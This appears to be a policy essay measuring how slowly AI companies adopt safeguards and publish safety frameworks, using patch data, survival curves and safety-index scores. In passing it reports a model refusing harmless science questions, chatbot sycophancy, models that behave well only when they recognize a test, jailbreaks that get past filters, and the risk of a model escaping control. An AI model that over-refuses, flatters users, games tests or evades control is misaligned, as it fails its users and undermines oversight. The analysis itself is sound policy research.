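With ordinary software, coverage also depends on customers installing the patch. A vendor can release a good patch within days and still have millions of vulnerable copies in use a year later.

In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues measured this delay on 8.4 million Windows computers running Symantec security software. They used records from 2008 to 2012 to track 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Word and Adobe Reader. For each flaw, they noted when the first patched copy appeared and how many vulnerable computers still lacked the patch on each later day.

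The vendors released fixes quickly. Patching began within a week before or after the flaw became public for 77% of the flaws, and within a month for 92%. Installation was much slower. Only 37% of the updates reached 90% of the vulnerable computers during the study, and only a little over a quarter reached 95%.

| Program | Days to reach half of vulnerable computers | Days to reach 90% | Share of updates that reached 90% |
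|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |

The times are medians of only the updates that reached the given percentage. Firefox therefore seems to reach 90% sooner than Chrome, although most Firefox updates had not reached it when the study ended. Leaving out these censored cases makes the slower program look faster than it is. Averaging AI companies' delays can create the same error if it leaves out companies that haven't acted yet.

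The researchers could date the first known attack code for 54 flaws. In the median case, at most 14% of the vulnerable computers had a patch when that code appeared. Some of the code appeared before a patch existed, so customers' delay in installing patches was only part of the problem.

Even programs that updated silently took a median of 27 days to patch half of the vulnerable computers, compared with 41 days for programs that needed the user's help. Security analysts patched half of theirs in 18 days, compared with 45 for users in general.

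An earlier study had found that 97% of active Chrome browsers got a new version within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues' result for Chrome was much slower, partly because they also counted installed copies that people rarely opened. Both figures can be right. The earlier one describes the browsers people use every day, but the rarely opened copies also matter because an attacker can sometimes trick a computer into opening a file with an old program that its owner has forgotten.

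Flaws in shared code caused a further delay. The study included 80 flaws that each affected two programs. The second patch came a median of 11 days after the first, and 118 days after it in the worst case, which gave attackers time to learn from the first patch. Such delays occurred even within one company. Adobe began patching a flaw in Flash Player six days before it patched the same flaw in Adobe Reader, which contained a copy of Flash.

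The data are old, and everyone in the sample had chosen to run security software. The study also couldn't detect when someone had deleted a program, which would make patching look slower than it was. Still, the gap between days and many months is too large for such errors to explain.

The comparison with AI works only for some models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everybody at once, and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. Downloaded models are more like old copies of Adobe Reader, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch. The problem is worse for models, because a person who wants the unsafe version for a crime has every reason to keep it. Protections for downloaded models therefore have to be in place before release.

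### Five imaginary companies

Gaps in adoption within companies add to the gaps between them. Suppose five companies account for all use of AI. The three largest adopt a fix, but two of them leave it out of some of their products, and the two smallest don't adopt it at all.

| Company | Share of all use | Share of its own use with the fix | Covered, as a share of all use | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
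| A | 40% | 90% | 36% | 4% |
| B | 25% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| E | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 76% | 24% |

Three of the five companies have adopted the fix, so adoption is 60%. Coverage is higher, at 76% of use, because the adopters are large. A malicious user can still choose D or E, or one of the products that A and B left out, so this coverage may do nothing to stop them.

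Companies that have adopted the fix account for 9 of the 24 uncovered percentage points. If B applied the fix everywhere, coverage would rise by as much as if E did. A campaigner who looked only at the list of adopters would contact E but not B, because the list doesn't show that B's adoption is incomplete.

### When the average matters

For sycophancy, average coverage is a good guide to how much a fix helps. Most people use the chatbot they already have, and a flattering answer from E doesn't undo an honest one from A. If the fix halves the number of flattering replies, and every company's chatbot started with the same rate of flattery, the total falls by 38%, half of the 76% coverage. Extending the fix to another product helps roughly in proportion to how many people use that product.

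The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some people, though perhaps not many, want the flattery. If A's most attached users leave its honest model for D, coverage falls even though no company has removed the fix. The average is still the right measure, but one has to recalculate it after users have had time to move.

### When the least protected model matters

Help with weapons is different because the user chooses the model for its weak protections. One permissive model can be enough for the whole attack, so the danger depends mostly on the least protected model that can give real help. If D's and E's models provide no more information about biology than a textbook, their lack of filters is harmless for now. The weak points are then the uncovered products of A and B, even though everybody counts both companies as adopters.

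But a company that takes this reasoning too literally could decide against useful safeguards, because not every dangerous person compares models. Suppose 30% of those who seek such help (another invented figure) try only the chatbot they already use, while the rest keep looking until something works. Coverage of 76% would then stop about 23% of all those seeking help, even if D and E had no safeguard. Searching also takes up the others' time, and each refused request gives a company a chance to notice them and close their accounts.

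Grok's case suggests that convenience matters even to people with bad intentions. An app for undressing women in photographs had already appeared in 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, but the international uproar came when the feature was free and built into a huge social network. Restricting Grok properly would almost certainly have protected many people, even though determined users had other tools.

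A model can also have a safeguard that barely works. If a well-known jailbreak gets past its filter, the model may be the easiest source of dangerous help even though it has a filter. The least protected model is the one from which testers can most easily get dangerous information, and its developer may not be the one that has adopted the fewest safety practices.

Neither measure suits the risk that a model escapes human control, because each model adds to the total risk. A company that properly protects its own model reduces that total, even if another company is careless. A widely used chatbot may also add less to the total than a more powerful model that only its developer's staff can use.

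### The argument for a legal minimum

Competition puts the most pressure on companies with a reputation to lose. The last company without a safeguard may instead benefit from holding out, because it can pick up the customers the others refuse. In the imaginary market, once D adopts a strict filter, E is the only company left for people who want to avoid one. Competition therefore gives E less reason to adopt the filter just when its adoption would do the most good. A law can reach a company that doesn't care about its reputation, which is why Adler wanted to raise the minimum standard.

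A legal minimum would also help the careful companies, because none would lose sales by paying for a protection that its rivals must pay for too. It would reduce the danger from the clauses that let Anthropic and OpenAI lower some safeguards when a rival is less careful, because no company could legally go below the minimum.

X's second restriction offers some direct evidence. X blocked people from generating the images only where the law forbade them, and said it did this to comply with the law, so in this case the law decided who got the protection. A law could also close gaps inside a company by requiring a developer to list every model and every way of reaching it, state which safeguards apply to each, and let an outsider test them. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, but it largely lets them choose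 their own safeguards.

There are serious objections.

A national law may not cover E if E is abroad or has released a model that anyone can download. X's rule has the same weakness, since it gave women in countries without such a law less protection than women in Britain. This gap matters most for weapons, where one uncovered model can defeat the law's purpose. But if E's model is a year behind the others, a law that covers A to D gives everyone else about a year to prepare before equally dangerous help is freely available. That delay could help a lot, though it isn't a permanent solution.

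**Companies may stop at the legal minimum.** A company that might have tried to outdo its rivals can point to the law and do no more. X did this with newly generated images, but in the same announcement it went beyond the legal minimum by applying its limit on editing everywhere. A legal minimum may also make customers and journalists less curious about which companies do more.

**Legislators may pick the wrong safeguard.** AI changes much faster than statutes, so a law could still require a particular kind of filter after something better exists. Requiring a result is more flexible. For example, a regulator could limit how often a standard set of dangerous requests succeeds through any publicly available way of using a model. That needs a reliable test, though, and developers already struggle to tell whether a model is safe or is behaving well only because it has recognized a test. If a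 poor test were written into law, companies would have a reason to train their models to pass it.

Strict rules block legitimate work, as when Fable 5 refused harmless science questions. A company can loosen an overly strict filter in its next release, while a legislature may take years to loosen a law. Exempting vetted scientists would help, but someone has to vet them, and a student at a small university may find it much harder to get approved than a professor at a famous one.

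The cost of audits favors big companies, because a team of a thousand people can afford an audit that would ruin a team of ten. Requirements that start at a dangerous level of capability would exempt most small developers, whose models are far below it. They would still cover a small company with a very dangerous model, which seems right, since the harm from an attack doesn't depend on the developer's size.

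**Governments have interests of their own.** The Pentagon buys AI, and it punished Anthropic for keeping limits that it wanted removed. A government with the power to set safeguards could weaken them or exempt itself. Publishing the rules and test results would make this easier to notice, at least outside classified work.

The case for a legal minimum is strong for help with weapons and for altered photographs of real people, because the victims can't protect themselves by choosing a better product. It is weak for sycophancy, because a company that reduces it helps its own users whatever the others do, and a legal standard for how much a chatbot may agree with someone would be hard to write and unpleasant to enforce.

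## Measuring how late companies publish safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to date than most safeguards. A company can change a filter or a training method without telling anyone, but a framework only counts once it is public, and the document usually carries a date. Anthropic and Adler both rely on these dates, though they draw different conclusions about the race to the top. (A date doesn't tell us whether the framework is any good.)

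### Twelve companies and their dates

The nonprofit METR keeps the most useful list of companies that have published a safety framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* named twelve in December 2025.

Three of the dates are exact. Anthropic announced its policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI dated the beta version of its Preparedness Framework 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), and Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

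The other publication dates can be narrowed down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2024 as the year for Naver, a South Korean internet company. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which seems to run in order of publication, puts Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, between Google DeepMind and Naver. The remaining seven companies all published in early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, so at most five frameworks can be older. All seven companies were on METR's list by 14 March.

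| Company | First version | Months after Anthropic | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (beta) | 3.0 | Version 2, 15 April 2025 (18.9 months) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 7.9 | Version 2.0, 4 February 2025 (16.6 months) |
| Magic | May–December 2024 | 8–15 | |
| Naver | May–December 2024 | 8–15 | |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Fuller version by June 2026 |
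| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA | January–March 2025 | 15–18 | |
| xAI | January–March 2025 (draft) | 15–18 | Final version, March–December 2025 (18–27 months) |

Most of the frameworks published in 2026 were updates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covered nine large developers up to 3 June, found fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found none from the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and no full one from Mistral, the leading European developer.

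The "few months" that Anthropic reported refers to OpenAI, which took three months, and Google DeepMind, which took almost eight. The 17 months in *Don't rely on a race to the top* refers to Meta. Both claims are accurate for the companies they name, except that almost eight months is longer than "a few" usually means. Neither figure is typical of the companies that followed, although Meta's is much closer.

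A company's lag can depend on whether drafts count. xAI had only a draft in March 2025, so its lag is 15 to 18 months if drafts count and 18 to 27 months if they don't. An equally strict rule would exclude OpenAI's first framework, which was a beta. If only Version 2 counts, OpenAI followed Anthropic after 19 months, later than Meta. That seems too strict, because OpenAI (2025) described the framework it published in December 2023 as guiding the deployment of its most advanced models. The fairest solution is to record both dates and check whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

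### The companies that haven't published

The eleven followers in the table took an average of between 12 and 15 months to publish. As with the software patches, this average understates the delay because it leaves out the slowest companies, which have yet to publish.

An average of this kind also looks better when calculated earlier, because slower companies enter it only once they publish. At the end of 2023 OpenAI was the only follower, so the average was three months. After Google DeepMind published, it rose to five and a half months, although no company had become slower.

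To include companies that haven't published a safety framework, we need a list of companies that were expected to publish one, made without regard to which did. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) provides such a list. In May 2024, the sixteen companies on it promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

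Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty signatories. The UK government added names to its official page on 7 February 2025, and a comparison with METR's list suggests that these were Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax.

All twelve companies that have published frameworks are among them. The other eight are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). These eight had not published a framework by December 2025, so their lags are censored, and each is at least 27 months.

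If we give each of the eight companies that have not published its minimum delay of 27 months, the average for the nineteen followers rises to at least 18 months. That average is still too low, and it grows by almost two weeks for every month in which none of the eight publishes.

### The survival curve

A better method is to plot the share of companies that have not yet published a safety framework at each date. Statisticians call this a survival curve because medical researchers use the same kind of graph to show how many patients are still alive.

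The share of the twenty signatories without a published framework started at 95%, because Anthropic published on the first day. It fell to 90% after three months, when OpenAI published, and to 85% after eight months, when Google DeepMind did. Magic and Naver brought it down to 75% by the end of 2024. It then fell to 40% within about ten weeks and stayed there until December 2025.

The median lag is the time the curve took to reach 50%, or ten companies. Five companies had published by the end of 2024 and twelve by 14 March 2025, so the tenth published between those dates. The median is therefore between 15 and 18 months. It doesn't depend on when, or whether, the last eight companies publish, which is its main advantage over an average here.

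The calculation is harder when we lose sight of some companies earlier than others. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the shares that remain after each date on which somebody publishes:

*S* = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

Here *n* is the number of companies still under observation that haven't published just before a given date, and *d* is the number that publish on that date. In early 2025, for example, seven of the fifteen remaining signatories published, so the curve fell from 75% to 75% × 8/15, or 40%.

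The estimate is fragile after December 2025 because the Future of Life Institute followed only two of the eight companies, Mistral and Z.ai, from then until June 2026. If Z.ai had published a framework in May, that alone would have halved the curve from 40% to 20%, because the formula assumes that the other six companies were just as likely to publish. That assumption is doubtful for a company that may have stopped building frontier models.

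### How the answer changes with the definition

The median of 15 to 18 months depends on three choices: when the clock starts, which companies count, and what counts as a framework.

Measuring delays from Anthropic's policy fits the idea of a race to the top, but it seems unfair to companies that had promised nothing at the time. We could instead measure from the Seoul summit, when thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework. Seven of those thirteen had published one by December 2025, so the median delay is that of the seventh company to publish. It is between 7 and 10 months if xAI's draft counts. If the draft doesn't count, the seventh framework is xAI's final version, and the median could be as high as 19 months, about twice as long.

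NVIDIA is a more extreme case. It published its safety framework at least 15 months after Anthropic, but no more than five weeks after the UK government updated its list of signatories.

The choice of companies matters because the Seoul list leaves out some important developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed. Adding these two does not change the median, since twelve of the twenty-two companies have published. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. If we add all of them, only about 30% of companies have published, so there is no median yet. That list is probably too broad, since some of these companies may not be building frontier models.

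The result depends most on what counts as a framework. The Seoul commitments call for capability thresholds, but METR found them in only nine of the twelve documents. Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's had none. If a framework must include thresholds, only 45% of the signatories had published one by December 2025, as they had promised to do.

A looser standard would raise the total to fifteen of twenty by including three documents that METR doesn't count: IBM's summary of its existing AI governance, Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection's "Our policy on frontier safety", which Wang and colleagues cite. They also cite an overview of Meta's safety policies written for the UK summit of November 2023. Counting it as a framework would cut Meta's lag from 17 months to about two.

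| Companies and start of the clock | What counts | Published by December 2025 | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories, from Anthropic's policy | METR's twelve | 12 (60%) | 15–18 months |
| 20 signatories, from Anthropic's policy | Only those with capability thresholds | 9 (45%) | Not reached after 27 months |
| The 20 plus DeepSeek and Alibaba, from Anthropic's policy | METR's twelve | 12 of 22 (55%) | 15–18 months |
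| The 20 plus all signers of the Chinese commitments, from Anthropic's policy | METR's twelve | 12 of 39–42 (about 30%) | Not reached after 27 months |
| 13 signatories without a framework at Seoul, from the summit | Drafts and final versions | 7 (54%) | 7–10 months |
| 13 signatories without a framework at Seoul, from the summit | Final versions only | 7 (54%) | 10–19 months |

These counts all omit one Chinese framework, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues also mention reports that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results. A company can therefore follow some of the practices that a framework describes and still count as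 a non-publisher.

### The deadline set at Seoul

The steep drop in early 2025 is the best clue to what made companies publish. Seven companies published between 1 January and 14 March, around the Seoul deadline, which the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives as 10 February, when the summit in Paris began.

In the fifteen months before that, four companies had followed Anthropic, about one every four months. At that pace, we would expect fewer than one new framework in those ten weeks. No new frameworks appeared in the nine months afterward.

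Companies that already had frameworks also paid attention to the deadline. Google DeepMind (2025) issued version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February, six days before the deadline. On 7 February, OpenAI published a progress report on the promises it had made at earlier summits.

This cluster of frameworks began within weeks of a deadline that governments and companies had set almost nine months earlier, so the deadline explains the timing much better than rivalry does. Imitation can also produce a cluster, if one company publishes and the next is embarrassed into following, but that could start at any time.

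Government summits may have influenced even the two fast followers that Anthropic named. On 26 October 2023, 37 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2023) described the Preparedness Framework it was developing in a paper for the UK summit. The British government was promoting such policies at the time, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* noted with approval. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit began. A forum post from that week, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expressed the hope that the company had rushed to publish in time for the summit and would soon add detail. The post's explanation was a guess, but it is consistent with the dates.

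Anthropic's example probably still influenced theslower companies, but largely by giving governments a model to promote. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without those documents, governments might have asked for something vaguer, or for nothing. This explanation doesn't involve customers or recruits, who are central to the usual account of the race to the top.

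Rivalry could still have affected who signed. When a company's main competitors are about to make a public promise on safety, not joining them looks bad. The publication dates can't show whether this happened, because they only cover the period after the companies signed.

Magic is the best candidate for a company that followed others without having promised to publish a safety framework. It published one in 2024 and was not among the original signatories. But METR was publicly encouraging companies to write such policies, so Magic may have been responding to METR more than to any competitor.

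DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with the American developers but made no promise at Seoul, and neither had published a framework by June 2026. The three Chinese companies that did sign had not published one either, while twelve of the seventeen signatories from elsewhere had. This rough comparison is therefore not strong evidence that the promise led companies to publish.

Public safety commitments seem to work best when someone in the company's own country will ask about them. China's government didn't sign the Seoul summit declaration, so it had less reason to hold Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI to their own commitments. It already required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security before release, though these rules mostly concern content. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely defer to their government on safety.

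Five signatories outside China missed the deadline, and the commitments contain no penalty for doing so. METR named the missing companies, and a civil society group launched a tracker of which signatories had kept their promises. By December 2025, METR had counted no late frameworks despite this publicity. If competition put strong pressure on slower companies, we would expect at least one of them to have caught up by then, since they had twelve examples to copy.

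### Laws in Europe and the United States

Three sets of legal rules now refer to safety frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice appeared in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models who don't sign must comply with the underlying law in some other way. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which has very similar text, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

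The laws came too late to explain the twelve companies' first frameworks, which all existed by mid-March 2025. They also don't seem to have led a thirteenth company to publish one. METR found no new publisher by December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found none among its nine companies by June 2026.

This is weaker evidence against the laws than it seems. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, those that build frontier models and have annual revenues above $500 million. It names five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and all of them had already published safety frameworks, so the law could not have made them publish their first ones sooner.

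SB 53 can stop these companies from withdrawing or ignoring their frameworks, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) caution in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what would legally count as a violation.

The laws may also have improved existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller versions from five companies to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. The timing fits, as it did with the Seoul deadline, but the number of revisions alone would be a poor measure of this effect. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from 2023 to the end of 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. This faster pace is weak evidence of the laws' effect, because Anthropic addresses their requirements through other documents,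 including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and gave different reasons for its largest revision.

Measuring adoption by publication can miss frameworks written under the European rules. Companies that sign the Code have to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires companies to post theirs on their websites. A European developer such as Mistral could therefore have given regulators a framework that it hasn't published. From 2025 onward, the survival curve should have two versions, one for publication and one for submission to a regulator, though outsiders can draw only the first.

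The RAISE Act is unlikely to provide a better test, because it will mostly cover companies that California already covers. A Chinese law would be much more informative. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require its frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. Such a law would apply to the three Chinese companies that missed the Seoul deadline, and to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never had one. If all five published frameworks soon after the law took effect, having failed to do so for years after their American rivals did, there would be little doubt that the law was the cause.

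## Measuring the gap in what frameworks say and how companies score

To see how far behind a follower is, we have to compare what the frameworks promise as well as when they were published. Naver published its safety framework before Meta did, but Naver's has no capability thresholds and doesn't cover the security of the model's weights. Meta's includes both.

### Nine common elements

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine have capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and nine state how often the company will test its models. Eight include conditions for halting development.

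The rarest element, present in seven, is a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that commitment, a company can test a model carelessly and wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold.

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR recorded only whether each element is present, so their frameworks can still differ in quality. For example, G42's capability thresholds cover only biological threats and cyberattacks, while Google DeepMind's also cover manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment.

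### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve documents in far more detail. They work with SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Their 65 criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

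On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information and 50% for a decent description with important gaps. Fuller descriptions get 75%, 90% or 100%. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may". OpenAI gets 90% for its safety advisory committee, while Anthropic gets 10% on that criterion because it only asks for feedback. Anthropic gets 75% for making one executive responsible for its policy, while OpenAI gets 0%. The overall score is a weighted average, with more weight on the criteria the researchers consider more important.

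The scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. An earlier version of the study gave Anthropic 35%, so a one-point difference between two companies means very little. The table lists the companies in rough order of publication.

| Company | METR's elements (out of 9) | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
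| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The four companies that followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks in 2023 and 2024 average 18.5% in SaferAI's scoring, hardly more than the 17.3% average of the seven that published in early 2025. Without OpenAI, the early followers average less than 14%. Publishing early therefore predicts little about how much a company promises, even though the early companies had more time to revise their frameworks before they were scored.

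The ranking also depends on what one scores. Meta and Google DeepMind are tied here, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. G42's third place needs some caution too because, as the study discloses, SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

### What companies could gain by copying each other

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54% if it copied the best-scoring framework on each of the 65 criteria. They call this the peer ceiling. One passage of the study gives 51% because it uses a lower figure for risk analysis.

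| Part of the assessment | Anthropic | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The median company could triple its score, to 54%, by adopting the best measures already in other companies' frameworks. Matching Anthropic would raise its score to 34%, less than half of that gain. The other 20 points would come from measures in other companies' frameworks, which Anthropic could also adopt. On 24 of the criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42 promises annual external audits and has a risk committee of senior managers, while NVIDIA promises regular safety drills.

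This is hard to reconcile with strong competitive pressure to match the best framework. The documents are public and any company could easily copy a paragraph about audits, but it would then have to pay for the audits, which may be why the paragraph hasn't spread. A company with weaker models can also promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon. So some of the unused room may be commitments that would be much harder for a leading developer to keep.

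The ceiling also helps separate practices that companies could copy from those that nobody has developed. Governance has a ceiling of 75% and a median of 20%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that this gap may be an adoption problem. The ceiling is probably high because banks and nuclear operators worked out how to run risk committees and audits long ago. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, and the methods may not exist yet. Competition can improve governance by leading companies to copy each other's practices, but they can't copy methods that nobody has developed.

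No company scores above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included a dedicated workstream for this that other companies could have copied, but OpenAI has since dropped it, and the practice no longer appears in any of the frameworks. No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, either.

### Updates that weaken a framework

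A revised framework can be weaker than the version it replaces. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, published that August, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing, wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement, and removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack ability.

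METR still counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds because of a passage about quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize". Counting elements this way can miss a large change in what a company has to do.

Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer in September 2025. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to tell who decides.

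Neither company explained these revisions, though they may have had good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed. Anthropic did publish its reasons when it weakened its commitment to pause. It made that change after SaferAI's assessment, so its 34% score applies to the older policy.

### Score gaps and time gaps

SaferAI's scores show the companies at one moment. The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times since December 2024, so the index can show whether slower companies are catching up. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas, including safety frameworks. Grades run from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and the overall score is the average of the six grades.

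There are two useful ways to express how far a follower is behind. The *score gap* is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same date. The *time gap* is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present score. If *L* is the leader's score, *F* the follower's and *t* the date of the comparison, then

score gap = *L*(*t*) − *F*(*t*)

time gap = *t* − *s*, where *s* is the first date on which *L*(*s*) was at least *F*(*t*)

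| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Score gap, July 2025 | Score gap, July 2026 | Time gap, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | | | |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 12–19 months |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 | Over 19 months |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.34 | Over 19 months |
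| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 | Over 19 months |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.02 | 1.78 | Over 19 months |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 2.19 | Over 19 months |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 | | 1.79 | Over 19 months |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 | | 2.33 | Over 19 months |

OpenAI's score gap shrank from 0.54 to 0.38 in a year, but its time gap was still more than 12 months, because its 2026 score of 2.28 was well below the 2.64 that Anthropic had a year before. Anthropic must have passed 2.28 between the first two editions. If its score rose steadily between them, it passed that score in February 2025, which makes OpenAI's time gap about 17 months.

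We know only that the other companies are more than 19 months behind Anthropic, because its score in the first edition was already higher than any of their scores in 2026.

The score gap and the time gap can change by very different amounts. From December 2025 to July 2026, OpenAI's score gap hardly changed, but its time gap grew from about 9 months to about 17. When a follower's score stops rising, its time gap grows by a month every month, even if the leader's score has also stopped rising. The time gap can therefore exaggerate a small difference in scores. If OpenAI had scored 2.64 in July 2026, it would have been only 0.02 behind Anthropic, but its time gap would have been 12 months. The time gap is more informative while the leader's score is rising, but the score gap is the better measure when it isn't.

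OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved closer to Anthropic over the year, while xAI fell far behind. The average score gap for the four was 1.10 at both the start and end of the year. The lowest score among the six companies that the first edition covered is a crude measure of the floor that Adler wanted to lift. It was 0.65 both in December 2024, when Meta was last, and in July 2026, when xAI was last.

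### Whether the followers improved or the leader stalled

A score gap can close because the follower improves or because the leader stops improving. In the year to July 2026, OpenAI gained 0.18 points and Anthropic gained 0.02. All of the narrowing came from OpenAI's improvement, but the gap wouldn't have narrowed if Anthropic had improved at the same rate. Anthropic still has room to improve, since its score of 2.66 is far below the maximum of 4.3.

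OpenAI had narrowed the gap more between the first two editions, when it gained 0.78 points and Anthropic gained 0.51. That is closer to what a race to the top should look like, because both companies improved and the follower improved faster.

The grades for each area show that Anthropic's flat average conceals a good deal of movement.

| Area | Anthropic, July 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
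|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | B- | B | C |
| Safety frameworks | C | B- | C | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A- | B | C- | C |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | B | B- |

In governance, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 2.0 points to 1.0, and 0.7 points of that drop came from Anthropic's lower grade. In existential safety, OpenAI rose from an F to a D+, the same grade as Anthropic. OpenAI was catching up overall but falling behind on safety frameworks, where the two companies had been level in 2025. Anthropic got its best framework grade so far in the same edition in which one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A panel can give a more detailed document a higher grade even if it contains a weaker promise.

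Leaders can also abandon a practice before anyone copies it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants, and for not training on users' data. By that December, the institute reported that Anthropic had deteriorated on both points, because its latest risk assessment included no such trial and it had begun to train on users' conversations by default. Dropping the trials left Anthropic level with the other companies on this point. In the 2026 edition, no company had run a human trial on the flagship model that the panel considered.

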